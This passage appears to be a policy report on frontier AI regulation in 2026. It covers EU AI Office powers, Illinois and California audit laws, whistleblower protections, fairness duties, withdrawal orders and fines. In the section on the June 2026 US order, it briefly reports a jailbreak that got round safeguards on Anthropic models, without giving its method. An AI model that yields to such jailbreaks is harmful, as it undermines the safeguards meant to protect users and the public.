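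If 5 to 15 providers have duties under Article 55, as the Code's drafters assumed, a unit of 36 people has two to seven for each company. They have to read the company's safety framework and Model Reports, follow up incidents and, if they use Article 92, design and run tests that the developer's own researchers haven't thought of.

The Office can draw on outsiders for some of this work, including the Scientific Panel's 60 members, who are mostly academics. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) also announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the Office on testing and evaluation. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised more EU capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, with the aim of having it running by 2027.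 For the first year or so, the Office will therefore have too few people to make full use of its legal powers.

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Resident inspectors would probably notice problems sooner than officials reading documents in Brussels. But Articles 91 and 92 deal with information and access to models and don't mention stationing officials in companies' offices, and many of those offices are in California.

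Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the Ministry of Science and ICT demand materials from a company that it suspects of breaching certain duties, including the safety duties for high-compute models, and send officials onto the company's premises to inspect its records. This is a clearer right of physical entry than the EU's, but it is meant more for inspecting documents than for examining the model. In most other places, government institutes and independent evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

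### The audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Illinois Act. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws, which only require a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk.

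In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit covers one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't strictly have to check them. The auditor will probably still learn something about incidents, because the framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to them.

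The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for material that could help someone steal a model. They could also make a thorough audit very slow, and the Act doesn't limit how strict they can be.

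The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it can choose a different one the next year. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also earn consulting fees from the same developer. The Act also doesn't prevent an auditor from taking a job at the developer soon after approving its paperwork.

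Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also get a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still withhold trade secrets and other protected material. The developer may not redact a finding just because it is critical, though an official who can't see the original will struggle to tell why a passage was redacted.

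An unfavorable audit carries no automatic penalty, but the Attorney General can sue if it shows that the company broke its own framework. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". That is probably the best argument for audits, because without one the Attorney General might never learn that a company had skipped a test it promised to run.

### Checking compliance and checking safety

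A company may promise in its framework only that senior managers will consider test results before a release. If they release a model even though a trial showed that it helps volunteers plan the production of a pathogen, an auditor in Illinois would find the trial records and the minutes of the managers' meeting, and should conclude that the company did what it promised.

A safety auditor would have to judge whether the trial was good enough, whether the safeguards work and whether anyone should release such a model. Cooley expects AI audits to involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", which would bring them closer to safety audits. But the Illinois Act would require an auditor to measure how well a safeguard works only if the company's framework promised a particular level of performance.

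Article 92 comes closest to a safety audit because it lets the AI Office run its own tests and investigate a risk directly. Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, under which developers would have to disclose what they decided but would remain free to decide it themselves.

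Her proposal would make audits more useful, because an outsider could see that one company stopped testing after a week and another after three months. Someone with authority would still have to decide whether a week was too short, and for most risks no legislature has made that decision.

### California's two audit laws

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A year later they passed two bills about auditors, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

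The final text of **SB 813**, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are safety auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

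The law rules out any requirement to hire such an organisation as a condition of developing or operating a model in California. A company might still hire one, because a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard in a later lawsuit over harm from the model. The court doesn't have to treat it as proof that the company behaved properly.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, which the final law does not include. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as the first of its kind in the country and calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The claim that it is the first is doubtful, since Virginia's governor approved a bill on independent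 verification organisations in April, as FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records.

**AB 1405** covers compliance audits, which check whether a company has the internal controls to obey state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules.

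Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This is stricter than the Illinois rule, which covers only financial interests. An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

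The two laws impose obligations on auditors and a state agency, but not on frontier developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction and said it would prefer Congress to make independent technical assessments compulsory. It makes sense to decide who is qualified to audit before requiring companies to hire auditors. Illinois imposed the requirement first, and its initial audits are due on the same day as California's criteria for verification organisations.

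### Who is qualified to audit a frontier developer?

The Illinois Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will qualify at first. Accounting firms have audit experience but may not understand the models, while AI safety researchers may lack that experience or be too close to the companies.

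Auditors also need standards to audit against. The Illinois Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards exist. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing has no objective standards. Its representative warned legislators that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing. The Chamber is right that the standards are missing, though it has an obvious interest in avoiding audits. SB 813's criteria and working groups may help to provide such standards.

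The EU's Code of Practice allows for the same shortage. Signatories are supposed to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but one exception covers companies that have searched and failed to find any.

A few dozen people with the right skills could audit every frontier developer, because very few companies train frontier models. But the AI Office, government institutes and the developers themselves all want to hire the same people, and the developers can usually pay far more. Companies have also promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, which will add to the competition. Compliance checks are easier to staff than safety checks, because a good compliance auditor with a few technical advisers can establish whether a company followed its own procedures.

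### Employees who report problems

An auditor mostly sees what a company has written down, but employees may know that a test was rushed or that managers ignored a warning. California already has whistleblower protections for some of these employees, and the Illinois protections start in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Cooley's comparison of the three state frontier laws mentions whistleblower protections only for these two states.

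Both laws bar a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the frontier law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. In Illinois, it also covers reports to the state's emergency agency.

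Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers must receive the reports every quarter, but a report accusing one of them doesn't go to that person.

California's SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This protects a member of the safety team, but probably not an engineer who works on model speed and learns by chance that colleagues skipped a test. Late amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, even though a company may use them to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that these amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

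California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only when they report a violation of the law. This leaves a serious gap for frontier AI, because a company with a lax framework can create a grave danger without violating SB 53. An employee outside the safety team who reported the danger might have no protection under either law. Extending the special protection to everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, would add little burden. Companies might have to deal with more mistaken reports, but the requirement of reasonable cause already discourages careless ones.

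Anyone working with a provider of AI models can use the AI Office's own whistleblower tool to report a possible violation confidentially, so it covers more people than the American protections do. The Office has a separate channel for businesses that build products on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which protects contractors as well as employees, applies to reports about breaches of the AI Act. But at most frontier developers, the people who know most about the models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office, but if her employer fires her for it, she will probably have to rely on American law.

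## Fairness, human rights and human oversight: duties on uses of AI

Most binding rules on fairness, human rights and human oversight apply to companies that build or use AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring, lending or policing. Companies that train general-purpose models have to document catastrophic risks, but hardly any law requires them to check whether a model treats women and men alike.

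Suppose a software company makes a tool that ranks job applications, using a general model it pays a frontier developer to access. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. All three companies influence the decision, and the law treats each of them differently.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The hiring tool is on the list of uses. Under the Act, its maker is the "provider" and the supermarket chain is the "deployer".

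Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 10 requires it to use data that suits the tool's purpose, examine that data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. For instance, it might give the tool thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the rankings. The Act doesn't specify how large a gap between them is acceptable.

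Bias testing often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. In July 2026, EU legislators used Regulation 2026/1744 to widen an exception for this purpose. Providers of ordinary AI systems and models may now use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, but this permission "does not create any obligation" to do so. Testing a general model for discrimination is therefore easier for a frontier developer, but still optional.

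Both companies have duties on human oversight. The tool maker must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, override its ranking and switch it off. The supermarket must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The July amendment weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support the development of that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level.

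Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify who might be harmed, how, and what they will do about it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the hiring tool, but the supermarket normally wouldn't.

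The model's developer has a smaller role. Under Article 25, it must agree in writing with the tool maker on the information, technical access and other help the tool maker needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by fines, and developers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. This duty to help another company do its own testing is the closest the high-risk rules come to a fairness duty on the developer of a general model.

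If the supermarket asked a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the tool maker's product, it could become the provider itself, because it would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's developer would then have to cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use might be enough. If the frontier developer sold its own hiring tool, it would have all the provider's duties. The AI Office would supervise that tool and could inspect the company's premises in the EU.

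### Why the rules moved to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The regulation cites delays in setting up national enforcement authorities, as well as late technical standards. Legislators thought the added costs to companies of keeping the old date were unjustified. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing that Yicai cites.

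The reasons for the delay are genuine, since a tool maker can't easily prove that its data is good enough without a standard or an authority to ask. But public authorities and standards bodies caused the delay, and job applicants bear part of the burden. According to the regulation's preamble, the changes are to be made "without reducing the level of protection", which is hard to accept when protection for applicants starts 16 months later.

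A high-risk system on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Tool makers therefore have a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid major design changes. That may be difficult if the tool is built on a general model, because developers retire old models every year or two, and switching to a new one could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

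### Prohibited practices

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the July amendment left the original bans in place. They cover eight practices, including social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime, and indiscriminately scraping photos to build facial recognition databases. The ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work directly affects the hiring tool, because the Commission's guidelines apply it to job interviews too. It has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

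Most of these bans cover uses of AI, so a company that supplies a general model will rarely break them. But two new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system is illegal if its purpose is to generate this material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design or training.

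A frontier developer that offers an image generator to the public is the provider of that system, so it has to build the safeguards. In this case, the EU has turned human dignity into a duty on the makers of general-purpose systems. It could do this because the harm is in the image itself, whereas the harm in a ranking of job applicants becomes apparent only when someone compares it with many others.

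### Colorado's law, old and new

Colorado passed the first broad American law against AI discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that its replacement dropped this duty, along with mandatory risk programmes and impact assessments. Robert Rodriguez, the replacement's sponsor, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he might have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

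The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), on 14 May 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The law relies mainly on disclosure. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated system. If the employer rejects someone, it must explain the system's role within 30 days and let the person correct false data. The applicant can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

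The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the primary evidence, such as the application itself, rather than simply default to the system's output. No one is required to test the tool for discrimination.

The law covers an automated system only if it materially influences a decision, and the state's rules make this influence hard for employers to deny. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the rules, which the Attorney General adopted on 19 November, presume that a score influenced the hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. The supermarket can rebut this presumption only with evidence of how its recruiters actually decided.

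The model developer's duties depend on what it knows and how it sells the model. If it markets or contracts for the model's use in hiring decisions, it must document the model's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and give notice of important updates. It has no such duties if the tool maker built the model into the tool without the developer's actual knowledge. The law also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its usage policy prohibits that use. These exemptions give developers a reason to write the prohibition into their policies and to avoid learning too much about their customers.

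An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a company whose product uses another firm's language models. The company would have to obtain the developer's documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to customers.

Enforcement looks limited. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Attorney General has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise wouldn't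 bind him and asked for at least a year's delay. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

Even this limited law may not start on time. The frontier developer xAI sued over the 2024 version, arguing that it was too vague and violated free speech by requiring AI outputs to conform to the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case. It argued that the discrimination provisions unconstitutionally forced companies to consider race and sex, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state has agreed not to enforce either version until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

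xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, so it is due in mid-December, and a ruling could easily come after 1 January. The new law has removed the duty that the Justice Department disliked most. The free-speech objection may survive, because a law based on disclosure still requires companies to say things.

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside California's rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

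### South Korea's high-impact rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act counts hiring and loan decisions among its "high-impact" uses of AI. According to Cooley, the operator of a high-impact system must explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, summarise its training data, protect users according to a plan, provide for human intervention and keep records. The operator need only "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, so this duty is closer to an aspiration.

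These duties took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's. The practical difference is smaller for now, because companies have a one-year grace period in which the government offers guidance instead of penalties, according to BABL AI's *South Korea’s Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*.

The table applies the three sets of rules to the hiring tool.

| | EU (from December 2027) | Colorado (from January 2027, unless the court case delays it) | South Korea (in force, with a grace period) |
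|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test for discrimination? | Tool maker | Nobody | Nobody specifically; operator must try to assess effects on rights |
| Who must provide human oversight? | Tool maker designs for it; employer assigns the people | Employer, if a rejected applicant asks and it is commercially reasonable | Operator of the high-impact system |
| What does the general model's developer owe? | Information, technical access and other help under a written agreement | Documentation and notice of updates, but only if it sold the model for such decisions | Probably nothing under the high-impact rules if it supplies only the model |

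China is the main exception to this pattern. Its national standard for generative AI includes tests for nine kinds of discrimination. But the tests check a chatbot's answers for prejudiced statements, so a model could pass them and still rank women's applications lower than men's.

### Other routes to the developer

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so Article 55 covers such harm. The first draft of the Code of Practice included large-scale illegal discrimination in its main list of systemic risks. The final version doesn't include it in the four compulsory risks, but lists discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among the examples that signatories should consider when they look for further risks.

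This leaves the decision largely to the developer. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because small, old models discriminate too, a signatory could reasonably conclude that bias in hiring doesn't qualify as a systemic risk. The AI Office could disagree, particularly if one model came to influence a large share of Europe's hiring, but it would have to argue the case.

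Discrimination law binds an employer whatever software it uses, and courts have begun to consider claims against the software's suppliers too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in 2024 allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a claim against the maker of screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. That theory would be harder to apply to a developer that only supplied a general model and had no part in choosing among applicants.

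Colorado's new law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the company that used the system in discrimination cases brought under existing state law. A developer can't use its contract to pass on liability for its own discriminatory acts. It is liable only if the company used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, so a usage policy that prohibits hiring decisions would again offer some protection.

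**Data protection law.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency, SCHUFA, was itself making such a decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, the maker of a hiring tool might be responsible for its rankings even though the employer sends the rejections. A frontier developer that supplies the underlying model is one step further from the decision. The regulation binds the developer more directly when it trains on personal data, but those duties protect the people in the training data more than the people whose applications the model later ranks.

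### Inclusion, shared benefit, democracy and sustainability

Some values in the strategies translate into almost no concrete duties for frontier developers. Of these, sustainability translates into the most. Providers of general-purpose models must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office. They must therefore measure or estimate energy use, but they don't have to limit it or publish the figures.

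On inclusion, the EU AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct on diverse design teams and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Colorado requires companies to make their notices reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English, which helps applicants understand a rejection but doesn't make the model more inclusive. The Code's compulsory assessment of harmful manipulation and the EU's rules on labelling deepfakes address democratic values indirectly. None of the main AI laws requires developers to share the economic benefits of their models, an aim governments would normally pursue through taxes and public spending.

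### A division of labour or a gap?

There is a good case for placing fairness duties on the companies closest to the decision. Whether a hiring criterion is discriminatory depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons for using it. A requirement to lift heavy boxes may be lawful for a warehouse worker and unlawful for an accountant. The model's developer knows none of this, and other customers may be using the same model at the same moment to plan holidays or correct essays. A developer held legally responsible for every use might ban its customers from sensitive fields, including those who would use AI to make hiring fairer.

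The opposing view is that this arrangement assumes the company with the duty can carry it out, which may not be true when its tool is built on a general model. The tool maker must look for bias but can't inspect the trillions of words the model was trained on. When the developer updates the model, earlier test results may no longer hold. And if hundreds of hiring tools use the same model, an applicant whom it underrates could be turned down by every employer using those tools, although each employer sees only its own rejections.

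Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Yicai that it is hard to draw a single clear line of responsibility for AI. Basso thinks the organisations that use AI and the companies that supply the underlying technology must both bear some responsibility.

The division of labour makes sense for human review and for assessing effects on a particular group of people, because only the employer or public body can do either properly. It works much less well for bias testing. A frontier developer could run a standard set of tests on each new model and share the results with everyone who builds on it. This would be cheaper than having hundreds of small companies start from nothing, though they would still have to test their own products. The EU's rule on written agreements could lead to a similar arrangement after December 2027, if tool makers have enough bargaining power to insist on it.

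## Orders to withdraw a model, and fines

The EU and China can order a developer to take a frontier model off their markets, but California, New York and Illinois can't, so their laws depend on fines. The US federal government has no statute specifically for stopping dangerous models. In June 2026 it used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, and the company had to switch both off for everyone.

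### Withdrawal in the EU

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a provider of a general-purpose model to meet its documentation duties. It can require safeguards if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Oddly, withdrawal is the most drastic measure but has the fewest written conditions. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require safeguards, but it can seek a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why safeguards weren't enough.

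Article 93 calls all these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The full procedure could run as follows:

1. The AI Office collects documents or tests the model.
2. It may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
3. Otherwise, the Commission requests a measure, such as withdrawal.
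4. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. It must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can't exceed 50 pages plus annexes.
5. The provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The reply period comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

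This power is the closest thing the EU has to an emergency brake, but it has weaknesses. The Commission wrote it into a procedural regulation and it isn't in the AI Act, so a provider might challenge it in court. Article 101, which covers fines, doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a separate offence. The Commission must also know about a model in time to act before launch. Under the Code of Practice, the provider's detailed safety report is due only on launch day, so most orders would come after people had started using the model.

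A withdrawal covers only the EU market. The company could go on selling the model elsewhere and using it internally.

### China and South Korea

China controls public chatbots mainly before launch, by requiring a security assessment and a filing. Officials can delay a launch by not accepting the filing. Under Article 21 of the 2023 generative AI measures, they can also suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Neither power applies to a lab that does not offer its model to the public in China.

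South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the AI Basic Act. An order to stop breaching the safety duties might in practice require the company to take a system offline, but the Act doesn't mention withdrawing or recalling a model.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that the company received on 12 June. The letter ordered it to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

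The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly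 for chip exports to China, but never this broadly.

If Anthropic described the problem accurately, a power meant for weapons programmes is an awkward fit for a jailbreak that finds minor software flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the order extended export law from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. The controls ended before a court could decide whether that extension was lawful.

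Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

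The federal government can therefore shut down a frontier model in practice, at least briefly. But the order shut the model down only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving most of its American customers.

### What legislators removed from the state laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, but it did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely before training it, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety,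 the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

Pho recounts that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement and no bar on release. Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 too.

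New York's legislature also retreated. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before the Act took effect, the March 2026 amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

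"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, though courts apply something similar in every negligence case. Under it, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged that judgment. Under present laws, the state can challenge a developer mostly for failing to follow its own framework or for describing that framework dishonestly.

Illinois requires developers to file a disclosure statement and, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), to pay a fee. The statement resembles a licence, especially with the fee, but the state doesn't assess the model, and any developer can comply by filing the form and paying.

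A state attorney general might use general consumer law to persuade a court to halt an unlawful practice. But danger alone does not make releasing a model unlawful under any of the three frontier laws.

### The maximum fines

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to meet its duties under the Act, gives a misleading or incomplete answer, refuses to give access to a model, or disobeys an Article 93 request. The Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice, which may help signatories.

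California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois both allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys a corrective order. The government won't impose any fines before late January 2027 because of the grace period. China's 2023 measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws.

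OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, the year that would count for an EU fine imposed in 2026. The table compares OpenAI with a company that has just reached the $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws, using an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 per euro.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $13 billion | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($390 million) | About 3.5% (€15 million) |
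| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 0.008% | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act and Illinois Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act and Illinois Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.023% | 0.6% |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 30 million won | 0.00015% | 0.004% |

A company with revenue of $13 billion a year takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every 40 minutes. It would take in the EU's maximum in 11 days and South Korea's in less than a minute. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be $12 billion in the EU but still $1 million in California.

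A prosecutor could charge several violations at once, but to reach the EU's maximum fine for OpenAI, California would have to prove 390 violations, and New York or Illinois 131.

### When a fine deters

In the standard economic model of deterrence, associated with Gary Becker, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities detect and prove the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

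Suppose OpenAI could gain $20 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model a few days early. This figure is invented, but it is modest for a company that takes in about $36 million a day. The EU's maximum fine, about $390 million, would deter this if the chance of being caught were above about 5% (20/390). California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the company were certain to be caught, because it would still keep $19 million. A repeat offender in New York or Illinois would pay at most $3 million and keep $17 million.

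The EU's position is weaker than the maximum fine suggests, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, or $39 million, p would have to exceed 51%. That is a high threshold for a small unit that relies largely on what companies choose to write down.

The formula omits several things that companies worry about:

- **Reputation.** Customers and investors may avoid a company that broke a safety law. This could matter to Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares.
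- **Civil suits.** Victims can claim damages whatever the regulator does. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach.
- **Loss of a market.** If the EU supplied a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, which is only an assumption, a two-month withdrawal would cost about $430 million in sales. That is more than the maximum fine.

The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation probably deters breaches in the three states more than the fines do. But both deterrents depend on the public finding out, and much of what companies send to the states is confidential. Only a government that can order a model withdrawn can threaten a company with the loss of a market.

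### The enforcement record

By 6 December 2026, no government had announced a fine against a frontier developer under any of the AI laws in the table. The known formal steps, including one under export law, are these:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June; no published finding of a breach |
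| August | Alabama's Attorney General | Subpoena to OpenAI | No penalty announced |
| 24 August | AI Office | First formal information requests | No penalty announced |
| 30 September | California's Attorney General | Subpoena to OpenAI | No penalty announced |
| October | European Commission | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | Replies under assessment |
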